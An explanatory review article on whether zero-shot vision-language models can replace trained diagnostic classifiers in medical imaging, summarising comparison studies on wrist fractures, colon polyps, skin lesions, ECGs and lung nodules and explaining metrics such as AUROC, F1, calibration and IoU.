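# Can zero-shot vision-language models replace trained diagnostic classifiers? The evidence from medical imaging

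## How the two kinds of system reach a diagnosis, and how they are scored

Medical image classification uses software to decide whether an X-ray, scan or photograph shows a particular disease. The established tool is the trained classifier, a neural network that engineers fit to images doctors have already labeled. A newer tool is the vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text together and can relate one to the other. Some VLMs can answer the question "is there a fracture?" about a picture of a wrist, although nobody trained them to read wrists. The practical question for a clinic is whether it must still collect labels and train a network or can use an existing model instead.

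Labels are the main expense in training a diagnostic classifier. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) reports that even methods using one per cent of the usual labels would need 1,000 to 2,243 of them on three large public chest X-ray collections. The resulting network also covers only the diseases labelled in its training data, so a hospital that wants to add another has to start a new round of labelling.

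### Making a trained classifier

A study of wrist fractures in children shows the usual procedure. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 20,327 radiographs from 6,091 patients at the University Hospital Graz, each annotated by expert radiologists. They set aside 1,000 patients for the final test and divided the rest into a training set (70 per cent) and a validation set (30 per cent) for checking and tuning during development. They split the data by patient because putting two views of the same wrist in different sets would inflate the score.

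The network was a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers made of small filters. *Development and optimization of AI algorithms for wrist fracture detection in children* explains that such filters pick out features like horizontal or vertical edges. The last layer outputs a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of a fracture.

Training compares p with the label y (1 for a fracture, 0 for none) by means of a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Haupt and colleagues used the standard one for yes-or-no tasks, binary cross-entropy:

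loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a broken wrist, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. After every batch of 32 images, the training program adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss, for at most 20 passes through the training set. The network started with filters learned from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The team first trained only a new final stage, then adjusted the upper 60 layers as well.

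To turn a probability into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a threshold above which the software reports a fracture. The threshold should be chosen on the validation set, and here the best value was 0.329, well below the 0.5 one might expect. A lower threshold catches more fractures but raises more false alarms, and a hospital can change it later without retraining the model.

Training on labelled images does not guarantee a good classifier, especially when there are few of them. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Class Pediatric Wrist Fracture Subtype Classification*, a pilot study, trained three networks to sort 940 radiographs from the same Graz collection into five classes. The best network averaged 37 per cent correct per class, where guessing would give 20. Sorting fractures into types is harder than detecting them, but comparison with a classifier this weak would make any competing model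 look better than it is.

### Asking a model that already exists

Zero-shot means using a model on a task with no task-specific training and no labelled examples in the prompt. The model's training data may still have contained similar material. Computer vision researchers first used the term for recognising categories absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model CLIP, widened it to cover performance on unseen datasets. The makers of commercial chatbots do not disclose their training data, so a "zero-shot" result on a public X-ray collection may involve images the model was trained on.

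There are two quite different zero-shot routes, and the difference decides how anyone can score them.

A contrastive model scores how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP, the original, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in space. The similarity of an image and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. OpenAI's researchers trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that accompanied each image in place of hand-made labels. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible combinations, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

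Medical versions are trained on medical images instead of web pictures. BiomedCLIP's training set holds 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026, *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*). Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

To diagnose pneumonia with such a model, the user supplies two sentences, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The software embeds the image and both sentences and computes two similarities, s+ for the positive sentence and s− for the negative one. The probability is then

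p = exp(s+/t) / (exp(s+/t) + exp(s−/t))

where t, the temperature, controls how sharply a small difference in similarity turns into a large difference in probability. Suppose s+ is 0.27 and s− is 0.25. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100, as *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) sets out, which amounts to t = 0.01. The two exponents become 27 and 25, and p comes to 0.88. At t = 0.07, the value from which CLIP's training started, the same image gets 0.57.

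So the probability depends heavily on the temperature, a setting unrelated to the patient. Changing it does not affect the ranking of patients, because at any temperature an image with a larger gap between s+ and s− gets a higher p.

The original CLIP method compares all candidate labels with one another and assigns them probabilities that add up to 1. Because one chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, Tiu and colleagues instead compared each disease with its own negation. This works only if the model represents "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" differently, and *LLM is Not All You Need* (2026), a comparison of older and newer methods, lists misunderstood negation among the persistent problems of these models.

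The zero-shot procedure can also be read as ordinary classification with an unusual last step. A trained classifier learns the weights of its final layer from labelled images, whereas here, as the CLIP paper points out, the text encoder generates them from a sentence. Adding a disease therefore requires one new sentence. Tiu and colleagues still needed labelled validation images, though, to pick a threshold for each disease and turn CheXzero's probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

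The second route uses a general-purpose multimodal chatbot that was not built for medicine, either a commercial model, such as those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, or an open one. The weights of the commercial models are not public, so the example here is the open model LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which the software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP's image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a small adapter network converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the word pieces that a language model takes in. The visual tokens go in front of the question, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time.

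The model outputs text. *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "classify it as 0 (normal) or 1 (pneumonia)". The user gets a single digit in reply, without a probability p, and so has no threshold to adjust. If the model raises too many false alarms, the user can reword the question, but that may not help.

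A partial remedy is to ask the model the same question several times with some randomness switched on. Byun and colleagues drew 16 answers per image from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model, and used the share of positive answers as the score. This score is coarse, with only 17 possible values, but it allows the cutoff for a positive diagnosis to be adjusted. It also takes 16 times as much computation. Compared with a single answer, it clearly improved the ranking of patients on retinal photographs but hardly changed it on slides of bowel tissue.

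### Scoring the answers

Every measure of a yes-or-no diagnosis is calculated from four counts: true positives (TP, ill and flagged), false negatives (FN, ill and missed), false positives (FP, healthy and flagged) and true negatives (TN, healthy and cleared). Sensitivity is the share of ill patients flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients cleared. A system's operating point is its sensitivity and specificity at one chosen threshold.

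Neither figure means much alone. A tool that flags nine patients in ten at random has a sensitivity of 0.90, which looks good by itself. The table compares it with a useful tool whose sensitivity is only 0.80, first in a test set where half the patients are ill, then in a clinic where one in twenty is.

| Measure | Calculation | Random tool, half ill | Useful tool, half ill | Useful tool, 5% ill |
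|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
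| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A tool that guesses at random gets a chance-level score on balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation, but it can still get a high F1. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are ill), so it ignores the healthy patients whom a tool correctly clears.

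The last two columns describe the same tool, but F1 halves and the positive predictive value falls from 0.89 to 0.30. In a clinic of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 135, of whom 95 are healthy. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue compiled by a panel of more than 60 specialists, warns against comparing accuracy, predictive values, F1 or Matthews correlation between datasets with different shares of ill patients. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J can be compared across such datasets. Many studies, including that of Haupt and colleagues, build test sets that are half ill and half healthy, so their predictive values don't apply directly to an emergency department.

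Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad once each group has equal weight. Doctors rarely want that in a cancer screen. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, argue that researchers should derive the measure from the clinical question, and suspect that failing to do so is one reason so much medical imaging software never reaches practice.

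All of these measures depend on the choice of a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three ill patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the ill patient has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. With so few patients, changing one score can change the AUROC a lot. Careful studies report a 95 per cent confidence interval, often by redrawing the test patients at random a thousand times or more and recalculating the AUROC each time.

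Calculating AUROC requires a score for each case, which a chatbot that answers only yes or no doesn't provide. Reinke and colleagues advise against calculating AUROC from such answers, but note that a growing number of papers report measures like it anyway. Yes-or-no answers give a single operating point, and if it is joined to the corners of the graph with straight lines, the area underneath equals the balanced accuracy. Tiu and colleagues could not give an AUROC for their three radiologists because they too had answered yes or no.

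The two can still be compared fairly by adjusting the trained classifier's threshold until its sensitivity equals the chatbot's, then checking which one clears more healthy patients. A classifier's AUROC of 0.90 can't be compared directly with a chatbot's accuracy of 0.70, because the two metrics measure different things.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images to which a well-calibrated system gives a probability of 0.8, 80 per cent show the disease. A system can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, adjusting the temperature in the contrastive formula changes the probabilities but not their order. With a chatbot, the prompt can include a request for a confidence figure. When Haupt and colleagues asked for one on a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 1.5 Pro returned 90 for 99.4 per cent of the images, whether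 or not its answer was right.

Some studies also test whether the model can locate the disease. The model draws a box, which is compared with an expert's by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule counts an IoU of 0.5 or more as a hit. Two equal square boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of only 0.33. Comparing boxes catches errors that image-level scores miss. For example, a model that mistakes a normal growth plate for a fracture still gets full image-level credit if the bone is broken elsewhere.

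Many headline figures also depend on whether the scoring counts images or patients. Haupt and colleagues counted a patient as positive if the software flagged any one view. That is sensible in an emergency room, but it raises the rate of false alarms. If errors are independent, a tool that wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy images would wrongly flag 36 per cent of healthy patients with two views each.

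### What "substitute" could mean

People who ask whether a VLM can replace a trained classifier may mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

The strictest standard for replacement is equal accuracy on the same task. A hospital that has a working fracture detector, or could train one, would want to know whether a zero-shot model does as well on its own patients at an acceptable operating point. Only a test of both systems on the same images can settle that, and such tests are scarcer than the volume of publications suggests. In January 2026, *LLM is Not All You Need* still found few studies that compared VLMs with conventional networks in one controlled design.

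In a looser sense, a zero-shot model can replace a trained classifier if it performs acceptably where no classifier exists. *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026) used zero-shot models to detect hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, on CT scans because the researchers could find no public trained classifier. They then adapted the models using the hospital's own scans and reports, without diagnostic labels. The result still fell short of published trained classifiers, which average a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.90. For a hospital without access to any of those classifiers, the relevant comparison is with its doctors' unaided performance.

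The third sense is one system for many tasks. A department might accept somewhat weaker readings of each image type in order to maintain only one model, but an average score over many tests can mislead here. The model in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) beat its zero-shot rivals on 10 of 11 benchmarks, with a mean score of 0.674. Its individual scores ranged from 0.824 for finding polyps in endoscopy images to 0.460 on one set of retinal photographs, and on pneumonia it scored 0.722 against a rival's 0.911. A clinic would therefore have to check the model on each task it means to use it for.

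Several kinds of study address these questions. Comparisons on the same images measure the accuracy gap directly, but only for the disease and models tested. Benchmarks built from expert cases compare VLMs with specialists or with one another on difficult material, but often leave out trained classifiers. In stress tests, researchers alter the image or the question and check whether the answer changes when it should, which can reveal a high score that doesn't reflect diagnostic ability. External tests use images from a hospital or country that supplied no training data. Clinical trials measure what happens when doctors work with the software, which comes closest to what patients care about.

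Dates matter in all of these studies. Haupt and colleagues tested autumn 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August and September 2025, and published in June 2026. Their results still hold for those models, but a clinic choosing a model at the end of 2026 would have different ones to choose from.

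## General-purpose models and trained networks tested on the same images

Haupt and colleagues tested a trained network and three general-purpose models on radiographs of 1,000 children, half of whom had a broken wrist. The network, an Inception v3 trained on radiographs of other patients at the same hospital, classified 82 per cent of the children correctly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 50 per cent correctly, which is chance level, and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 55 per cent correctly.

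The team decided in advance to measure how far the chatbots would fall short of the network and which kinds of error would cause the gap, rather than test whether the chatbots could match it. They kept the images simple by excluding every child with a cast, a metal implant or a finding that the original radiologists had marked as uncertain. They gave the chatbots each radiograph separately and at full resolution, with one standard prompt and the randomness setting at zero. They gave the network copies shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

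| System | Children with a fracture flagged (of 500) | Healthy children flagged (of 500) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (trained) | 374 | 53 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 427 | 428 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 150 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 201 | 155 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity is higher than the network's, but this is misleading on its own because GPT-4o flagged 427 children with a fracture and 428 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "no fracture", and its flags were just as weakly related to whether a child had a fracture. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did measurably better than chance, with a Matthews correlation of 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16). On these figures, adjusting how readily GPT-4o or Claude flags a fracture would not help much, because each extra fracture caught would come with about one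 extra false alarm.

The breakdown by fracture type also suggests that the chatbots' answers barely depended on the image. The network found 96 per cent of displaced fractures, in which the broken ends have shifted, and 72 per cent of the subtler buckle fractures, in which the bone bulges without snapping. Any reader who relies on the image should find a higher share of the displaced fractures, but GPT-4o's sensitivity stayed near 85 per cent whatever the type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a quarter of the displaced fractures, and Gemini 1.5 Pro found 56 per cent. Haupt and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because it covers only children with fractures and so leaves out false alarms.

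The prompt also asked for up to three boxes around the fracture. Every "yes" came with at least one box, and the boxes often looked plausible. But on the 1,009 images that showed a fracture, their mean overlap (IoU) with the radiologists' boxes was only 0.07 for GPT-4o, 0.02 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. At most 0.6 per cent of the images had a box that met the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, and at most 2.4 per cent had one that met a threshold of 0.3. Many boxes were on open growth plates or soft tissue. Some of the correct "yes" answers were therefore probably accidental.

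The models' stated confidence did not help either. The team combined each answer and its confidence into one score, with a confident "yes" ranked highest and a confident "no" lowest. The AUROC of that score was 0.49 for both GPT-4o and Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 65 out of 100 on its wrong answers and 56 on its right ones.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these images, because other researchers got very different figures from one of the same models. *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology* (September 2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.87 on children's fractures, with 70 healthy controls. The paper attributes the difference to the images, the method and, above all, the mix of injuries. Buckle fractures made up 79 per cent of the Graz cases, whereas 37 per cent of the fractures in the newer study were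 displaced, and Gemini detected all the displaced fractures.

The mix of fractures can explain only part of the difference between the studies. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 84.5 per cent of the non-displaced fractures in the newer study, but barely more than half of even the displaced ones in Graz. The mix also doesn't affect the proportion of healthy children a model clears, which was 0.87 in one study and 0.69 in the other. The same model can therefore look useless or respectable depending on the image set and the set-up, and neither paper establishes which result a given emergency department would get.

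Newer models may do better on wrists, but the evidence is still limited. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99.6 per cent of 50 wrist fractures. However, the test included no healthy wrists, so a model that always answered "fracture" would have scored 100 per cent. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5 Pro recognised only 64 per cent of the hand fractures.

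### Finding a polyp and naming its type

Another weakness of the wrist study is that it used only one prompt, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the wording can change a model's answers. Khalafi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts in *Vision Language Models versus Machine Learning Models Performance on Polyp Detection*, and their results give some idea of how much the wording matters.

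One study compared eleven systems on 2,258 colonoscopy images from 428 patients at two Iranian clinics. Half of the images showed a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall that can turn into cancer. The researchers trained a ResNet50 network and five older statistical methods on most of the images. They also tested two contrastive models, CLIP and BiomedCLIP. Between April and June 2024, they queried three general-purpose models: GPT-4 (the vision preview of November 2023), Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

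The two tasks were to decide whether an image showed a polyp and to classify polyps into six types. The reference for classification was the pathologist's microscopic diagnosis. For this task, the team averaged the F1 scores for the six types, weighting each by how common that type was. The sensitivities and specificities in the table are calculated from the paper's published counts.

| System | Detection: sensitivity | Detection: specificity | Detection: F1 | Typing: weighted F1 |
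|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (trained) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Random forest (trained) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine (trained) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 did far better on polyps than GPT-4o did on wrists. It missed more than a quarter of the polyps but raised few false alarms. Khalafi and colleagues rank it level with the random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, because both have an F1 of 0.81. GPT-4 has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.83 against 0.79.

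F1 is even more misleading for the models further down the table. CLIP flagged every image as showing a polyp, which gives an F1 of 0.68 because about half the images do show one, yet the paper describes its detection ability as moderate. Claude 3 Opus wrongly flagged 172 of the 179 normal images. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro are unusable because the paper reports an F1 of 0.19, while the published counts cover only 50 images and give an F1 of 0.90.

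The most surprising score is BiomedCLIP's balanced accuracy, which is within two percentage points of that of a network trained on some 1,800 images from the same clinics. If BiomedCLIP was used zero-shot, a clinic could have had a nearly equivalent detector without labelling any images. Khalafi and colleagues state that they used CLIP zero-shot, but for BiomedCLIP they describe only the original training. They don't report which sentences they matched with the images or how they set the threshold, and the abstract has an unfilled placeholder where BiomedCLIP's AUROC should be. They recommend BiomedCLIP for settings where training a network is not feasible, which suggests that they did not train it further themselves. This is only an inference, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

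The choice of threshold could greatly affect the results. CLIP's AUROC was 0.76, so it scored polyps higher than normal bowel more often than not. Its specificity was zero because the cutoff was badly placed.

The systems differed much more in classifying polyps by type. GPT-4 correctly identified 59 of 121 tubular adenomas, by far the most common kind, and 3 of 14 cancers, but none of the 46 polyps of the other four kinds. ResNet50 correctly identified 24 of 53 in the same four groups. The totals differ because the chatbots were shown only about 85 per cent of the test images. Khalafi and colleagues consider this weakness on the less common kinds more pronounced in VLMs than in traditional methods, but their own random forest correctly identified only one of the 53, which hardly supports that. ResNet50's lead also rests on small numbers, and it classified only one of seven villous adenomas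 correctly.

The study used the remaining 15 per cent of the test images, about 60, to choose a prompt. The plain version asked "What is this image?" and then what kind of polyp it was. The elaborate version addressed the model as an experienced gastroenterologist and ended with a list of seven possible diagnoses. With the elaborate version, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for detecting polyps and from 0.13 to 0.55 for identifying their type. Gains this large make any study with only one prompt less conclusive. However, part of the gain may come from listing the permitted answers, and Haupt and colleagues' prompt already asked for a yes-or-no label. In the main test, GPT-4 scored 0.41 for identifying polyp type, so the pilot figure was probably too high.

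ResNet50 may also have had an advantage, because its training and test images came from the same clinics. The paper does not state that the team split the images by patient. Patients had five images each on average, so pictures of the same polyp may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

Later models have not been compared with trained networks on these images. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (Vences, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, on 132 cases. All the models were more than 80 per cent accurate at separating polyps with cancerous potential from the rest, but the study did not test a trained network on the same cases.

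### Where a general-purpose model drew level

*GPT Fusion* (Frederickson, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, the most recent chatbot in any of these comparisons, on 1,009 skin lesions from the public Derm7pt collection. Each lesion has an ordinary close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image, taken through a magnifying skin scope.

The team compared GPT-5.5 with two trained classifiers. One was a ResNet-50 that they trained on MILK10K, another public collection, following its makers' published code. The other was the winning entry of a public melanoma competition, an ensemble that averages the output of 90 trained networks. Neither was trained on Derm7pt, so this was an external test for both.

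| System | Melanoma: AUROC | Melanoma: sensitivity / specificity | Any skin cancer: AUROC | Any skin cancer: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.750 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.806 | 0.84 / 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.743 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.760 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| 90-network ensemble | 0.924 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.859 | 0.75 / 0.88 |

GPT-5.5 had a higher AUROC than ResNet-50 on both tasks, although the lead was too small to be meaningful for melanoma and more substantial for skin cancer in general. When the systems had to answer yes or no, ResNet-50 was more accurate, classifying about 71 per cent of lesions correctly on either task, compared with about 62 or 63 per cent for GPT-5.5. The networks had an advantage here because the researchers had tuned the networks' thresholds for the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, whereas GPT-5.5 made its own decisions and answered "yes"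 too often. ResNet-50 was also better at naming the type of lesion (54 per cent against 43).

GPT-5.5's probabilities were informative, unlike the confidence figures in the wrist study. A clinic could presumably use some labelled cases to choose a better cutoff for them.

Frederickson and colleagues attributed the ResNet-50's weak performance to its modest architecture and the uniform images they had trained it on. The ensemble was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on melanoma and still ahead on skin cancer in general, although it was built only for melanoma. GPT-5.5 therefore matched a middling trained network tested on images from a new source, but did clearly worse than a strong one.

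The study mainly tested whether GPT-5.5 could combine the numerical outputs of both trained systems into a joint verdict, without seeing the images. For melanoma, the joint verdict only matched the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.923, but for skin cancer in general it reached 0.894, above either system alone.

A weak trained network explains another apparent tie. *LLM is Not All You Need* compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with a trained ResNet-50 on 160 chest images from five classes: normal lung, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia, coronavirus and tuberculosis. Gemini classified 78 correctly and the ResNet-50 77. The network had learned from only 112 images per class, with all but its final stage frozen. The paper presents the result as a sign that a zero-shot VLM can be as effective as a trained network on some complex tasks, but both systems were wrong on more than half the images, too often for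 either to be useful in a hospital.

The other image task in the same paper had more training images, 1,687 pictures of skin lesions, and the two models no longer performed equally. A small network with three convolutional blocks distinguished malignant from benign lesions with an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers prompted Gemini to work through the checklist that doctors use for melanoma, including whether the lesion was wider than six millimetres. They had reduced the images to 128 by 128 pixels, which probably made the checklist harder to apply.

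### Commercial products on ECGs and chest X-rays

Most of the trained systems described so far were research models, but a hospital is more likely to buy a finished product. Two studies compared such products with chatbots on electrocardiograms (ECGs), charts of the heart's electrical activity that doctors use to recognise a heart attack. Both studies supplied the ECGs as images.

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, tested a trained system and two general-purpose models on 928 public ECGs from a heart hospital in Pakistan, 239 of them from patients having a heart attack. The trained system, ECG Buddy, is a Korean product in routine use at several hospitals, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) reached 0.57 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) reached 0.52. One of the paper's listed affiliations is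 ARPI, the company that makes ECG Buddy, so an independent repeat would be useful, but a biased choice of settings is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The chatbots graded the likelihood of a heart attack on a five-step scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top grade, "definite", to 97 per cent of the heart attacks and 94 per cent of the other cases. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66 per cent, lower than the 74 per cent it would have scored by calling every patient free of a heart attack.

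Two experienced clinicians also reviewed a sample of the written explanations. They judged 2 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations fully correct and 23 completely wrong. For Gemini, they judged 12 of 37 fully correct and 20 completely wrong. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of right and wrong diagnoses, so these figures are not overall error rates. But they show that a fluent explanation is not evidence that the model read the ECG correctly.

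The second comparison, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), used newer models. In February 2026, Akar, Kokulu and Sert gave the same 36 ECGs to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, ten emergency physicians and Queen of Hearts, a network trained to recognise a blocked coronary artery. All 36 patients had undergone an emergency examination of their arteries, which found a blockage in 24.

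Queen of Hearts detected 23 of the 24 blockages and raised four false alarms among the other 12 patients. ChatGPT 5.2 detected 13 with one false alarm, and Gemini 3 Pro detected 14 with six. The five specialists, by majority vote, detected 16 with one false alarm. The AUROC was 0.96 for Queen of Hearts, 0.81 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for Gemini.

With so few patients, the difference in AUROC between Queen of Hearts and ChatGPT could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The evidence for a difference in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.006), but Queen of Hearts also used a more lenient threshold for a positive result. ChatGPT 5.2 clearly performed better than chance and came within three cases of the specialists. The increase from GPT-4o's 0.57 to ChatGPT 5.2's 0.81 may not reflect progress, because the two studies used different patients and tested for different things.

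Akar and colleagues also showed each chatbot every ECG five times, in separate sessions, and the answers often changed. Agreement across the five runs ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Queen of Hearts always returns the same output for the same image. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence averaged 94 per cent when it was right and 93 per cent when it was wrong, which made it hardly more useful than Gemini 1.5 Pro's stated confidence on children's wrists.

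Two papers together provide the comparison for lung nodules, which are small round shadows on a chest X-ray that can be an early sign of cancer. In *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on a public set of 100 X-rays from Moscow, 83 of which went through every model. They did not test a trained network on its own. The closest system was MedRAX, a framework in which a language model calls on other tools, including a network trained on chest X-rays.

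MedRAX and BiomedCLIP tied for the highest accuracy, at 0.71. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best general-purpose model, at 0.65. It correctly identified 93 per cent of the normal X-rays but missed two-thirds of the nodules. Llama 3.2 Vision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental all scored 0.60. XrayGPT, a small chatbot adapted to chest X-rays, scored 0.51 and often described earlier scans or other views it had not been given. None of the differences between the nine systems was statistically significant.

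In an earlier paper from the same Moscow centre, *Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software* (July 2024), Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues tested five commercial trained networks on this set. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 and their accuracies from 0.76 to 0.92, so even the weakest product scored above every model that Khovanova and colleagues tested. The set was hard to classify because half of the healthy controls had X-rays that looked abnormal until a CT scan cleared them.

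The two papers' results are not perfectly comparable. The product figures come from 95 of the 100 images, and Arzamasov and colleagues chose each product's cutoff using the test images themselves, which makes the products look better. They also applied a stricter standard that counted a nodule as found only if the software marked the right spot and labelled it a nodule. By that standard, the products found between 33 and 63 per cent of the nodules, with no false alarms, and their accuracy fell to between 0.66 and 0.81. The product that found the fewest nodules located about as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged. However, Claude only had to answer yes or no, and might well have done worse if it had also had to mark each nodule's location.

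### Whether the contests were fair

Unlike the general-purpose models, the trained systems had all learned from labelled examples of their task. Haupt and colleagues concede this imbalance but argue that outside researchers cannot remove it, because the makers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini keep the weights private and offer only limited fine-tuning on images. The team's conclusions therefore apply to the models as sold and leave open what a version adapted to radiology could do. The comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing between a chatbot subscription and a trained detector, because the hospital would be using the model as sold.

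A zero-shot comparison gives a weaker answer to the scientific question of whether these models pick up the relevant details in an image at all. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which presents Google's open medical VLM MedGemma, cautions that asking such a model for a diagnosis in words may give lower scores than fitting a task-specific classifier to its image embeddings. A model can fail a zero-shot test even when its image encoder has captured a fracture.

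Haupt and colleagues still suspect that "a structural limitation of current vision encoders" caused the misplaced boxes, and they doubt that a better prompt would have fixed them. Their experiment can't establish this, because they saw only the models' written answers, and an error in those could arise in the language part of a model as easily as in the image part. Their other argument is stronger. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave its confidence as 90 almost every time, and the absence of example images hardly explains this, since a request for a confidence figure has nothing to do with which label is right.

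The trained network in the wrist study also had its cutoff set on labelled validation images, while the chatbots got neither an adjusted cutoff nor examples in the prompt. Haupt and colleagues suggest adding five to ten example radiographs as a next step. A better cutoff alone would have changed little for these three chatbots, because their confidence scores ranked patients no better than chance. Lee and colleagues did choose the best cutoff for each chatbot they tested, and the chatbots still performed much worse.

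A more serious objection is that some networks were trained on data from the test hospital, which could make them look better than they would elsewhere. This applies to the wrist and polyp studies. The skin lesion results show that it matters, because a ResNet-50 tested on unfamiliar images did no better than GPT-5.5 on AUROC. But the melanoma ensemble was also tested on unfamiliar images and outperformed the general-purpose models by a wide margin, as did some of the products in Moscow. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, whose makers trained it on Korean X-rays, reached an AUROC of 0.93 there. Local training data probably widened the gap in some of these comparisons without being the main reason for it.

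Other imbalances favoured the chatbots. Haupt and colleagues chose Inception v3, an old and simple design, because it was easy to reproduce, and they expect that a modern trained system would have scored higher. Several of the test sets had also been public for years, so the chatbots may have been trained on some of the images, which would have raised their scores.

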